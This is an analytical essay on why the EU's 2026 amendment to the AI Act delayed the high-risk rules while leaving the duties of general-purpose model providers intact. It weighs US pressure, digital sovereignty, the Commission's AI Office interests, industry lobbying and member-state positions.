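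The next day, Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho replied that the EU and its member states had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their territory, Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) reported. She also said that the platform laws were not part of the trade agreement the EU had just reached with the United States, according to Eunews.

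European officials still had reasons to avoid a fight with Washington. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they feared Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine or start a trade war (republished in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*). In the same article, a senior EU official said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington over changes to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, while it prepared the simplification package.

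This remark is the best evidence for the claim of US pressure, because it comes from inside the EU and connects the planned changes to talks with Washington. But it is a single remark by an unnamed official, and *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) doesn't report what the Americans asked for or whether the Commission changed anything as a result. "Engaging" could mean negotiating over the text or merely explaining it. The article also mentions pressure from European groups. In its public response, the Commission said it remained "fully behind the AI Act" and was still considering whether to delay "targeted parts".

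Some coverage made the planned concession sound closer to what American model developers would have wanted than it was. PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025) described a grace period for "the most advanced AI models". The Financial Times had written about the highest-risk *uses* of AI, along with a pause for some generative AI systems already on the market. A grace period for high-risk uses would have helped the CV-screening firm but left unchanged the duties of the laboratory training a model above the 10^25 threshold.

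### What France and Germany asked for in Berlin

On 29 August 2025, four days after Trump's threat, France and Germany announced a summit on European digital sovereignty. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports that the same day, the French President and German Chancellor rejected foreign interference in the EU's digital rules, and their governments promised a joint proposal to simplify EU law on AI, cybersecurity and data. They evidently saw no contradiction between rejecting interference and simplifying the rules. The summit took place in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal.

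In Berlin, Macron asked for a "12-month postponement of compliance for high-risk AI systems" (Collymore, *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay*). The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that both governments supported a one-year delay of the high-risk regime (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). In these statements, neither asked for any relief for models. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* describes the postponement as one for large language models, but that doesn't match Macron's words or the proposal published the next day.

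The two governments were asking for a shorter delay than the Commission was about to propose, which was up to 16 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III. Sweden and Czechia had already been arguing for a later date for months, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. The high-risk delay therefore had strong support within Europe, regardless of what the Commission was discussing with Washington.

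The ministers' reasons were about competition. Le Hénanff said that uncertainty about the AI Act was slowing European innovation while the United States and China were ahead. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, wanted companies to build products first and then check carefully that they were safe, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025).

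On the same day, Macron described Europe's wish to design its own technology as "a refusal of being a vassal" and said that Europe had to innovate before regulating. Merz said that Europe had to move towards digital sovereignty and called for a "radical simplification" of regulation. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) reports both speeches.

These positions fit together because "digital sovereignty" has two meanings. The first is legal, that Europe makes and enforces its own laws whatever other governments think. The summit's *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) includes this meaning when it refers to "setting and enforcing our own legal framework". The second is industrial, that Europe has its own suppliers and doesn't depend on American ones. The German government emphasized this second meaning. According to the German Federal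 Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025), it takes digital sovereignty to mean "removing bureaucratic hurdles" and making practical rules that promote innovation. France and Germany's note to the other governments about the summit, published as the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), lists simpler regulation among the measures that would support sovereignty.

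The two meanings can support opposite decisions about the same rule. Giving the CV firm another 16 months is a loss in the legal sense, because the EU postpones enforcing its own law, but a gain in the industrial sense, because a European supplier gets cheaper and easier conditions. Both meanings mostly weigh against pausing the model rules. A pause would have looked like giving in to Washington, and most of the benefit would have gone to American developers, although Mistral would have gained something as well.

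France and Germany did want tougher action against American companies under one law, the Digital Markets Act. Their joint paper called for applying it to cloud computing and examining AI under it, according to heise online. But they avoided an open quarrel with the United States, and a French official told AFP that the summit was not about "confrontation". Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, noticed an "awkward silence" about American threats. The declaration doesn't mention the AI Act, so it doesn't commit anyone to defending the model rules.

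### What each claim predicts

Suppose the laboratory is American. If the US government could get one concession on the AI Act, it would have most reason to ask for relief from the model rules. Those rules mainly affect American companies, the US mission had already complained about the code, and the Commission's power to impose fines was still months away and easy to postpone. If American pressure decided the outcome, the laboratory should have gotten relief before the CV firm did.

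Washington would also have valued relief from the high-risk rules. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that American companies are the leading suppliers of both models and AI systems to the EU. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also warned that the law defined "high-risk" too broadly, according to Nolan. The delay is therefore consistent with American pressure, but that pressure should have led to other major postponements as well.

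The sovereignty claim, in its legal sense, predicts that the EU would keep the laboratory's duties and protect both its platform laws, a type of law Trump had attacked, and its data protection law, which restricts how American technology companies use Europeans' data. It supports only a weaker prediction about the high-risk rules, because they burden so many European companies that relaxing them needn't look like a concession to Washington.

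| Rules | If American pressure decided | If legal sovereignty decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rules | Relief first | No relief | No relief |
| High-risk rules | Relief, but lower priority | No clear prediction | 12 to 16 months' delay |
| Platform laws | Relief | No relief | Left out of the November package |
| Data rules | Relief | No relief | Commission proposed to loosen them |

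The Commission's enforcement of the platform laws fits the sovereignty claim. In April 2025 it fined Apple and Meta a combined EUR 700 million, which a White House spokesman called "economic extortion", according to Volpicelli and colleagues. At the Berlin summit the Commission announced investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) describes the package published the next day as covering AI, cybersecurity and data. But the Commission also started a general review of its digital laws at the same time, including the two platform laws, so some relief could come later.

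The data rules don't fit this explanation. The Commission proposed to make it easier to use data for training AI models, which would help American laboratories as much as European ones. Members of Parliament who spoke anonymously to Armangau and Genovese feared that the package would ultimately benefit large American technology companies. If officials had kept the model rules mainly to avoid appearing to surrender to the United States, the same concern should have made them hesitate to loosen the data rules.

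The package gave companies relief on data and high-risk systems, as one would expect if the EU were responding to American pressure, but many European companies wanted that relief too. The EU did not give way on models or platforms, where the US government's objections were most explicit. American pressure may have made the Commission keener on simplification in general, but it cannot explain why the package eased the rules for high-risk systems and not those for the most capable models.

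The sovereignty claim fits what happened to the rules for models and platforms, but so does the simpler explanation that governments wanted to help their own industries. The model rules and platform laws mostly burden American companies, while the data rules burden companies throughout the European economy. Governments that wanted to help their own industries would therefore have relaxed the same rules and kept the same ones, even if they didn't care how it looked in Washington. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for data protection, where the Commission did what European industry wanted.

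Washington may well have cared more about other issues by 2026, which would help explain why American pressure did not change the model rules. Its next big tariff threat concerned taxes on digital services, according to PBS's *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*. But that explanation would also mean that Washington wasn't directing the details of the AI Act amendment. The EU completed its trade deal with the United States in May 2026, the same month in which negotiators agreed on the amendment. If the model rules had been a bargaining chip, this would have been an obvious time to use it.

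### Who defended the model rules in the name of sovereignty

Very few politicians gave sovereignty as a reason to keep the model rules. Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act, five of them sitting members of Parliament, came closest in a March 2025 letter to Henna Virkkunen (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They began with the "current geopolitical situation" and urged the EU to stand strong. They also warned that developers of the most powerful models might adopt extreme political positions or facilitate foreign interference in elections.

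However, the letter's argument is based on fundamental rights, democracy and what the legislators had agreed. It doesn't mention the United States or argue that the EU should keep a rule because Washington opposes it.

Brando Benifei, its first signatory and the chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, told Fortune the next day that American pressure might have contributed to the weaker draft. He also said it was naive to think concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". But he was talking about a draft of the code, eight months before the Commission proposed the high-risk delay.

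Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that the EU would not trade away human rights, democracy or its values to placate the United States. Virkkunen insisted that the EU applied its technology rules fairly to companies from every country. Pinho's reference to a "sovereign right" was a reply to a threat about taxes and platform laws. None of these remarks specifically addressed the duties of model providers.

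At a German parliamentary hearing six days before the Berlin summit, Ruben Rupp, a member of the Alternative for Germany party, suggested that the EU was adding bureaucracy to put American companies under pressure, and asked whether the government had any sympathy for the American approach. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister for digital affairs, replied that Germany wanted a less bureaucratic AI Act but that AI was too dangerous to leave uncontrolled. He cited the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had helped write the code's safety chapter.

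The Bundestag's *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025) also records Jarzombek defending the Digital Markets Act by complaining that a large American company was pushing its server customers into a single cloud. He was willing to criticise American companies in public, but he defended AI regulation on grounds of safety.

Sovereignty was also missing from the main public explanations of the deal in 2026. When negotiations stalled that spring, Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, demanded less bureaucracy and fewer overlapping rules for European AI, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the agreement as a way to make Europe more competitive while protecting safety and fundamental rights.

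This silence is only weak evidence against the sovereignty claim. Trump had complained that European rules discriminate against American companies. If a commissioner had said during trade talks that the EU was keeping the model rules because they bind American companies, that would have confirmed his complaint. Officials who held this view therefore had good reason not to say so, and only internal papers or later testimony could show whether any officials held it.

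Commentators have linked the AI Act to sovereignty more freely, but mostly after the deal. In *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) wrote in July that Europe's legal stability had begun to look like an advantage as American politics disrupted companies such as Anthropic, though he doubted that regulation alone could make Europe independent. His argument concerns how the law may benefit Europe now, so it is not evidence of why legislators left the model rules alone.

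The US ban behind such commentary also came too late to shape the amendment, which negotiators had settled on 7 May. By mid-June 2026 the US government had blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced American models, and Macron was asking the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI how Europeans could get access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The ban gave Europeans a new reason to worry about depending on American AI, but the immediate problem was how to obtain the models rather than how strictly to regulate the companies that make them.

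## The Commission's interest in its own AI Office

The Commission wrote the first draft of the 2026 amendment and is the only authority that enforces the model rules. It may have been more willing to delay the high-risk rules because doing so mostly postponed work for national authorities, while a delay to the model rules would have left its own AI Office with little to enforce.

By November 2025 the AI Office had overseen the writing of the code of practice and was due to gain the power to fine model providers nine months later. The European Commission later adopted detailed rules for evaluating models, which can involve outside experts and access to a model's source code. If the rules for models had been paused, the Commission could not have used these preparations for a year or more. Delaying the high-risk rules, by contrast, gave it more time to finish guidelines that were already late.

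The proposal also supports this explanation more directly, because in it the Commission asked legislators both to lighten companies' duties and to give its AI Office more power and staff.

### What the amendment gave the AI Office

The new powers are in Article 75, which sets out who supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models. The original version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model, but did not make the office the only supervisor.

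The European Parliament and Council made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. They also extended it to any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), regardless of who made the model.

Suppose the laboratory with the model above the 10^25 threshold sets up a subsidiary that uses the model to build a CV-ranking tool and sells it across the EU. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office would have supervised the model and national authorities would have supervised the tool, because different companies developed them. Now the AI Office supervises both. National authorities still supervise the independent CV-screening firm, which builds a similar tool on the same model.

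| Who or what needs supervision | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| CV tool built by the laboratory itself | AI Office, but not exclusively | AI Office only |
| CV tool built by the laboratory's subsidiary | National authorities | AI Office only |
| CV firm's tool, built on the laboratory's model | National authorities | National authorities |
| CV firm's tool, built into a very large platform | National authorities | AI Office only |
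| Unrelated employer that uses any of these tools | National authorities | National authorities |

If a national authority now suspects that the subsidiary's tool discriminates against women, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office has four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it can enter and seal the company's premises, copy its records, question staff and order access to the system. It can fine the company up to the same limits as national authorities can. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply with certain orders. For a company with an annual turnover of EUR 10 billion, that would be at most about EUR 1.4 million a day.

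The fines go into the EU's general budget, not to the office, but the office can make companies that break the rules pay the full cost of investigating them.

### The staff and the budget

The European Commission told national governments how many staff this would require in its slides *Omnibus VII* (2025), dated 15 December 2025. The AI Office would need 53 more full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. If the work stayed with the member states, they would need 117 posts between them.

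The figure of 117 comes from the Commission's staff working document, which the Council of the EU circulated with the proposal. The Commission assumed that the five largest member states, and five others with active AI industries, would each need a team of ten. The remaining 17 would each need one specialist:

10 × 10 + 17 × 1 = 117 posts

The Commission called this the absolute minimum, because companies usually release such systems in every member state at once and each authority would have to deal with them. That assumes national authorities would not divide the work. They could have let the authority in the company's home country take the lead, as data protection authorities do. The total also depends heavily on the size of the ten larger teams, which account for 100 of the 117 posts. If each had five people, the total would be 67, only 14 more than the Commission wanted for itself.

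The financial comparison is weaker still. The Commission calculated a saving of EUR 3.7 million a year by pricing every post, national or European, at EUR 60,000. (It counted 55 European posts here but 53 elsewhere in the same document.) But the budget attached to its proposal set aside about EUR 5.8 million for the 53 staff in 2027, or roughly EUR 109,000 each. The 117 national posts would cost EUR 7 million at EUR 60,000 each, so the saving would fall to about EUR 1.2 million. With the smaller national teams, central supervision would cost more than national supervision.

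The Commission may also have asked for too few people. It expected the office to supervise at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more inside platforms, and hundreds of smaller systems that platforms use. Three of the 53 posts were for a programme in which companies can test new systems under supervision, which leaves 50 people for enforcement. Each of them would be responsible for six or seven systems, even without counting the smaller ones.

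These errors favour the Commission's case for central supervision, but the sums are small for an institution of its size. The whole package, including equipment and other costs, came to EUR 11.9 million for 2026 and 2027, most of which the Commission would move from elsewhere in an existing digital programme. The growth would matter more to the AI Office, because the 38 posts that it could not fill internally about equal the whole staff of the unit that was evaluating models in August 2026.

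### How Parliament and the Council responded

According to the staff working document, many governments had asked for more central oversight because they lacked money and could not compete with private companies for specialists. Parliament had also strongly requested it during negotiations on the original law. The Commission had an obvious reason to emphasise these requests, but the legislators' later negotiating positions support its account. The law firm Lewis Silkin compared those positions and found that Parliament and the Council both backed the larger role for the AI Office. Both also wanted that role to cover systems made by companies in the same group, which the Commission had not proposed.

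The Council and Parliament limited what the AI Office would supervise. The Commission had wanted to leave national authorities only the AI systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes exceptions that the Cypriot presidency added for law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Parliament's position contained the same exceptions. The final law also leaves critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, to national authorities.

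Some of these exceptions take little power away from the AI Office. For police, border authorities and banks, the exception covers systems that they provide themselves. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the laboratory's model, the bank and the laboratory are separate providers, so national authorities would have supervised the tool anyway. The exception matters only if the bank or a company in its group also develops the model. The exceptions for courts and critical infrastructure are broader because they depend on what the system is for. National authorities will supervise software that helps judges interpret the law, even if the laboratory itself sells it.

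The Commission had proposed to define the AI Office's powers later, including the power to fine, in an implementing act that the Commission would adopt itself. Parliament and the Council instead wrote the powers into the law, in four new articles that also protect companies' rights. The office must show a company its preliminary findings before deciding against it, and it must publish its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The office must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

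The legislators also required that the AI Office receive "adequate resources". The preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only five of the 53 posts in the Commission's plan were for permanent officials or temporary agents. The rest were for contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. However, the requirement includes no figure and is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any posts.

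### The dispute over independence

At the December meeting, the Commission also answered questions about whether the AI Office would be independent enough to supervise the market and whether it would become a separate agency. It said that the new powers did not require an agency and that the office would remain part of the Commission, which already enforces competition law and other digital laws. It added that the office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and that the law's independence requirements for such authorities therefore did not apply.

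This may be right as a reading of the law, but it doesn't address the practical concern. The AI Office works under commissioners who also want to promote European AI, and the Commission negotiates trade with the United States. If the office found that an American laboratory had broken the rules, it would have to recommend a fine to the Commission, which might then be trying to avoid new tariffs. An agency with its own management would have been less exposed to these pressures, though it would have taken time to set up.

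The Commission's answer could reflect institutional interest, because an agency would have weakened its control. It could equally reflect a wish to have a working regulator quickly. The legislators accepted the arrangement. Their new articles rely on court review, publication and cooperation with national authorities, but do not guarantee that the office can act independently of the rest of the Commission.

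### Powers over systems and rules for models

This evidence shows that the Commission wanted a larger role for its AI Office, but not that it kept the model rules for that reason. The amendment to Article 75 concerns AI systems, and legislators could have adopted all of it while postponing the laboratory's duties as a model provider.

In the financial statement attached to its proposal, the Commission argued that the office could use its knowledge of models to supervise systems by the same provider. An official who accepted this would not want the office to stop examining models just as it took on hundreds of systems built on them. But the office could have kept studying models during a pause in the model rules, so this gave the Commission only a modest reason to oppose one.

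The Commission also proposed to give up its power to formally approve codes of practice for models. Approval would have made a code valid throughout the EU, but the Commission wanted to set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. If it had been determined to gain as much power over model providers as it could, it would have kept this power, even with little immediate use for it.

Another difficulty is that the high-risk delay postponed some of the AI Office's own new work. As the Commission explained to governments, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The office therefore gained sole responsibility for the subsidiary's CV tool when the amendment entered into force in July 2026, but it has no high-risk duties to enforce for that tool until December 2027. Until then it can enforce other parts of the law, such as the bans.

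However, this delay may have suited the office, which might not have wanted to use its powers straight away. The Commission planned a start-up period in 2026 and 2027, followed by full operation, so the high-risk rules for sensitive uses will begin at about the time the new staff are supposed to be ready.

That reply creates a problem, because the Commission's unit for evaluating models was also small, which gave it the same reason to postpone its powers over model providers. Its decision not to postpone them makes sense only if it cared more about using its existing powers than about avoiding work it was barely staffed to do. It may have, but institutional interest alone is consistent with either choice.

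Large technology companies also had reasons to want central supervision, which makes it harder to tell how much the Commission's own interest mattered. Central supervision lets a company that sells both models and systems built on them deal with one regulator instead of 27, and the largest such companies are American. In the Commission's consultations, some businesses asked for more oversight by the AI Office, but the staff working document doesn't give their names or home countries. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, reacted to other parts of the proposal. According to Euronews, it welcomed the high-risk delay and complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for systemic risk. A higher threshold would have left the AI Office with fewer models under its strictest rules, so the Commission's refusal to raise it is at least consistent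 with its institutional interest.

The Commission's influence was also greatest at the start. EU law gives it some protection later, because the Council can change a proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimous vote. But Parliament and the Council altered much of what it had asked for. They restored the registration of exempt systems, removed the Commission's control over when the high-risk rules start and wrote its enforcement powers themselves. They had no comparable stake in the AI Office's work on models, yet they left the model rules alone too. The Commission's interest can help explain why it proposed no delay for models, but the legislators must have had their own reasons for not adding one.

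### What evidence would show the motive

The most useful evidence would be a paper from before November 2025 in which officials considered delaying the model rules and explained why they decided against it. If they wrote that a pause would leave the AI Office without a role or with fewer staff, that would directly support the argument. If they cited the finished code or the difficulty of suspending duties already in force, that would count against it. Comments on the draft by other Commission departments and messages between the AI Office and Virkkunen's staff would also help. Evidence that the office itself asked for more time and its political superiors refused would be especially damaging to the argument.

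EU residents can ask the Commission for such documents, but it may withhold internal papers if their release would seriously undermine its decision-making. The closest published documents are the slides for national governments. Officials marked these for limited circulation, but wrote them to win support for the proposal and were unlikely to mention any wish to protect their own jurisdiction.

The Commission gave practical reasons for central supervision. In the staff working document, it argued that few people understand advanced models and that it is more efficient to employ those who do in one place than in 27 member states. For platforms, it wanted to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which it already enforces against the largest platforms. These reasons apply whether the model rules start in 2025 or 2027.

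Officials did defend their jurisdiction when governments asked in January 2026 whether a national test programme for AI systems could also examine the underlying model. They replied in the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2026), another set of slides, that the programme could test how the model behaves as part of a system but should not assess whether its provider complies with the model rules, because only the AI Office may do that. The 2024 law had already given the Commission this exclusive role, so the officials may simply have been reading the law correctly.

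## Who tried to change the model rules during the negotiations

In February 2026 France asked the other governments to raise the threshold for systemic-risk models from 10^25 to 10^26 computing operations, but the request failed. This is the clearest attempt in the negotiating papers to weaken the model rules. Trade associations had asked for changes to these rules in 2025, but once the negotiations began they dropped most of those requests or moved them to the back of their papers, so the rules needed little defence to survive.

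### What industry wanted in June 2025

Two associations published requests for a simpler AI Act in June 2025, before the model rules applied and before the code of practice was finished.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted a lasting exemption for general-purpose models already on the market. Providers would have had to comply only after changing a model so much that it counted as new, although the duties on copyright and training content would still have applied from August 2027. The association warned that companies might otherwise withdraw older models because compliance would cost more than the models were worth.

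DIGITALEUROPE's proposal would have been a large concession. Suppose the laboratory released its model, trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, in the spring of 2025. The law requires it to meet the systemic-risk duties for that model by August 2027. Under the proposal, it could have kept selling the model without ever meeting them, much as the CV-screening firm can keep selling a tool launched before the high-risk rules start.

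The German association Bitkom was more interested in the threshold. Its *AI Act Simplification* recommended a review every six months, because any fixed number would soon be out of date. In the long run, Bitkom wanted to supplement or replace the count of operations with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. This would not necessarily weaken the rules, since a capability test could exempt a large but harmless model and cover a smaller, more dangerous one. The grace period Bitkom wanted for the code of practice was only for signatories and would not have changed the start date of the model rules.

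Both associations wanted to abolish the Commission's power to demand a model's source code, arguing that authorities could not keep the code safe. They also worried that a company adapting somebody else's model might itself become a model provider. The Commission addressed much of this second concern in guidelines the following month. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For the laboratory's model, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 operations, far more than the CV firm would need to adapt it for ranking job applicants.

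Neither association asked to postpone or repeal the four duties for systemic-risk models, but Bitkom wanted to delay the high-risk rules by at least 24 months and fines by the same period.

### Fewer requests once the negotiations began

The lobby group CCIA complained in November 2025 that the threshold had not changed, but two months later it was no longer asking for a higher one. CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) makes eight recommendations, which range from setting fixed dates for the high-risk rules to giving every company the concessions meant for smaller ones. None would change the threshold or the duties of model providers.

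By February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE had also stopped asking for better protection for models already on the market, though it still wanted this for high-risk systems. It mentioned the model rules in a footnote, as an example of provisions that already applied and had a code of practice to support them.

In the last two sentences of their paper for the Federation of German Industries (BDI), Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) noted that the Commission had left the threshold unchanged. They proposed more flexible thresholds based on actual risk but didn't suggest a new number. The heading above these sentences also mentions Article 54, which requires foreign model providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the federation asked for no change to it. The six-point summary at the front of the paper doesn't mention the threshold.

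| Association's paper | Request on the high-risk dates | Request on the model rules |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE, June 2025 | Start 12 months after each standard is published | Exempt existing models, limit who counts as a provider, end access to source code |
| Bitkom, June 2025 | Delay of at least 24 months | Review the threshold every six months, more time for code signatories, limit who counts as a provider, end access to source code |
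| CCIA Europe, January 2026 | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | None |
| DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | The same fixed dates, in a separate law | End access to source code |
| Khubbeeva and Pühl, February 2026 | Delay of 24 months | More flexible threshold, no provider duties for sharing a model within a corporate group |

The associations had a practical reason to make few demands, since the delay would be little use if it became law after 2 August 2026 and every additional dispute made that more likely. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that EU laws had taken an average of about 20 months to negotiate in the previous parliamentary term, and the AI Act had taken 39. It complained that the Commission had tied an urgent delay to a reform that needed careful debate, and asked for a separate law to change the dates. BDI also asked for a separate law, while CCIA wanted one only if the talks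 took too long.

Time pressure explains why the associations' lists were short, but not which requests they kept. DIGITALEUROPE still included requests about registration, incident reporting, data protection and the CE marking of software. Its members evidently cared more about these than about the model rules. By then, the guidelines and the code had also addressed some of the worries from the previous June.

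### France asks for a threshold ten times higher

In the Council, Cyprus chaired the talks, circulated draft texts and collected written comments from the other governments. Those governments readily asked for changes, and their comments on the first draft ran to 226 pages, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

In its comments on the second draft, due by 26 February, France asked to raise the computing-power threshold to 10^26. It argued that the existing threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and placed heavy obligations on models without a proven systemic risk. The higher figure, it said, would focus attention on the models whose computing power justified it. The request appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects the views of 21 governments.

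By the rule of thumb from the start (operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens), a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the current threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Under the French proposal, it would have taken about 42 trillion. The laboratory, which used 10 trillion, would not have had the four systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated its model anyway.

Both of the Mistral models on Epoch AI's list would also have dropped below the higher threshold. France did not mention Mistral in its comments, and American models between the two thresholds would have benefited too. But the French government had wanted this change for some time. In January 2025, before any company had to follow the model rules, it asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing,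 France urges*).

France was therefore still interested in model developers when it joined other governments in asking for clearer rules on machinery, but its aims had become more modest. After opposing any binding rules for models in 2023, it accepted the duties in 2026 and tried to reduce the number of models subject to the heaviest ones.

France also wanted governments to keep more control over the codes of practice, which guide how companies comply. The Commission had proposed to stop approving codes through implementing acts, a procedure in which a committee of national representatives votes. France expressed a "strong reservation" because the proposed replacement, an opinion from the AI Board, would give governments less power. It also argued that codes approved through implementing acts would give companies more legal certainty. France lost on this point and on its attempt to apply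 the systemic-risk duties to fewer companies.

No other government asked for a higher threshold in its comments on the same article. This does not show that the others opposed one, because they all wrote at the same time and could not respond to the French text. They had little time to respond afterwards. The Council of the EU circulated the comments on 5 March, sent out its *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) the next day, and settled its negotiating position a week later.

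France could seek a higher threshold without the amendment, because the AI Act already allows the Commission to change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A government that failed to persuade the others in March could go back to the Commission in April. France therefore had less reason to hold up the whole law over the threshold, and other governments had a reason to leave the matter to the Commission.

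### What the other governments asked for

Germany's comments on the model rules were mostly about definitions. It wanted the law to state that a company does not become a model provider merely by sharing a model within its own corporate group. BDI, the German industry federation, had asked for this in almost the same words three days before the deadline. Either may have taken the wording from the other, since Germany had already submitted a position paper in October and comments in January.

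Germany also wanted the law itself to include the one-third rule for adapted models. Both changes would have helped companies that use models, such as a carmaker that adapts one for its subsidiaries, without easing the duties of the laboratory that built it. Germany did not take up BDI's other request, a different threshold, although France had signalled that it was open to one. Germany and France had jointly opposed binding rules for models in 2023, but Germany now wrote that it was important for the AI Office to supervise AI systems made by providers of systemic-risk models, except those in regulated products.

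The Netherlands proposed amending Article 101, which covers fines on model providers. The amendment would have left those fines unchanged and added fines for the AI systems that the AI Office was about to supervise, up to EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices. The Dutch government wanted legislators rather than the Commission to set the limits.

Austria proposed starting the high-risk rules on time and postponing only the fines, so that authorities could spend the first period giving guidance and requiring corrections. This would have removed much of the difference between the two sets of rules, since model providers had duties from August 2025 but faced no fines for a year. Under the Austrian plan, the CV firm would have had to test its data and write its documentation by August 2026, but without risking a fine if it misjudged what the law required.

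When the Commission proposed giving older generative AI systems six more months to mark their output in machine-readable form, some governments bluntly opposed it. Poland called the original date a "key red line", and Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed the extension. No government defended the model rules in this way. The Commission had not proposed delaying them, so their supporters had only the French request to object to, and most would have seen it only after sending in their own comments.

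### The votes in Parliament

Parliament approved its negotiating position in March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 in the responsible committees and 569 to 45 in the full Parliament. The three groups that wanted lighter rules for industrial AI set out priorities concerning products and business software, although they would have been natural allies for anyone who also hoped to relax the model rules.

Members voted on the whole package, so these totals don't show how much support each part had. A member who disliked the threshold but wanted the high-risk delay had good reason to vote yes. The totals also don't show which amendments members tabled, withdrew or lost before the final vote. If any member tried to change the threshold, the systemic-risk duties or the fines, the final law does not reflect it.

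The adopted law did not change the requirement for providers of systemic-risk models to keep records of serious incidents, although one trade-press report suggested that Parliament had changed it. Article 55, which covers these incidents, reads as it did in 2024. The Council's February draft did include a new rule on incidents, but it would have required makers of high-risk systems to report to the AI Office if that office supervised them. The trade-press report may have confused the two rules.

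The model rules became much harder to change after the negotiators reached their deal in May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement on 13 May and authorised a letter promising that the Council would accept the text if Parliament adopted it. If Parliament had amended the text at its June plenary, the Council would have been released from that promise less than seven weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start.

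The far-right group Patriots for Europe went further and moved to reject the amendment entirely. Rejection would not have changed the model rules, because the 2024 law would have remained in force. The laboratory would have had the same duties as before, and the CV firm would have had to comply on 2 August. Parliament adopted the deal instead.

### Whether fear of advanced models protected the rules

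Legislators may have left the model rules unchanged because they were worried about what the most advanced models could do. Some politicians expressed this worry before the Commission published its proposal, including the German junior minister Thomas Jarzombek and the former negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen.

Events in 2026 came too late to influence the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Those before the deal on 7 May could still have discouraged Parliament and the Council from adding relief for models. The American ban on foreign access to advanced models and the break-in at Hugging Face came after the deal, so they could not have affected it, but both may make legislators more cautious about future proposals to relax the rules.

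In their February comments on the articles about systemic-risk models, no government asked for stricter duties, and France argued that the law already covered too many models. This suggests that governments had not become more worried about these models during the winter. Their strong warnings about AI concerned other dangers. Poland wanted regulators to respond to new risks as fast as possible because it feared manipulated content during elections. Spain proposed a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, and Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported its aim. Governments wrote about harm that people were already suffering, and much less about biological weapons or loss of human control, the risks that the code's safety chapter was written to address.

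A legislator who feared advanced models might still have said nothing, because proposing stricter duties would have opened the chapter on models to amendments from all sides, and France had one ready. Silence is therefore consistent with either worry or indifference, which makes it hard to rule out that concern about advanced models decided the outcome. Testimony from negotiators could settle the question, but publicly, Parliament's lead negotiator and the Commission mainly cited competitiveness and simpler rules. Concern about advanced models helps explain why the EU has these rules at all, but there is little sign that it decided what happened to them in 2026.

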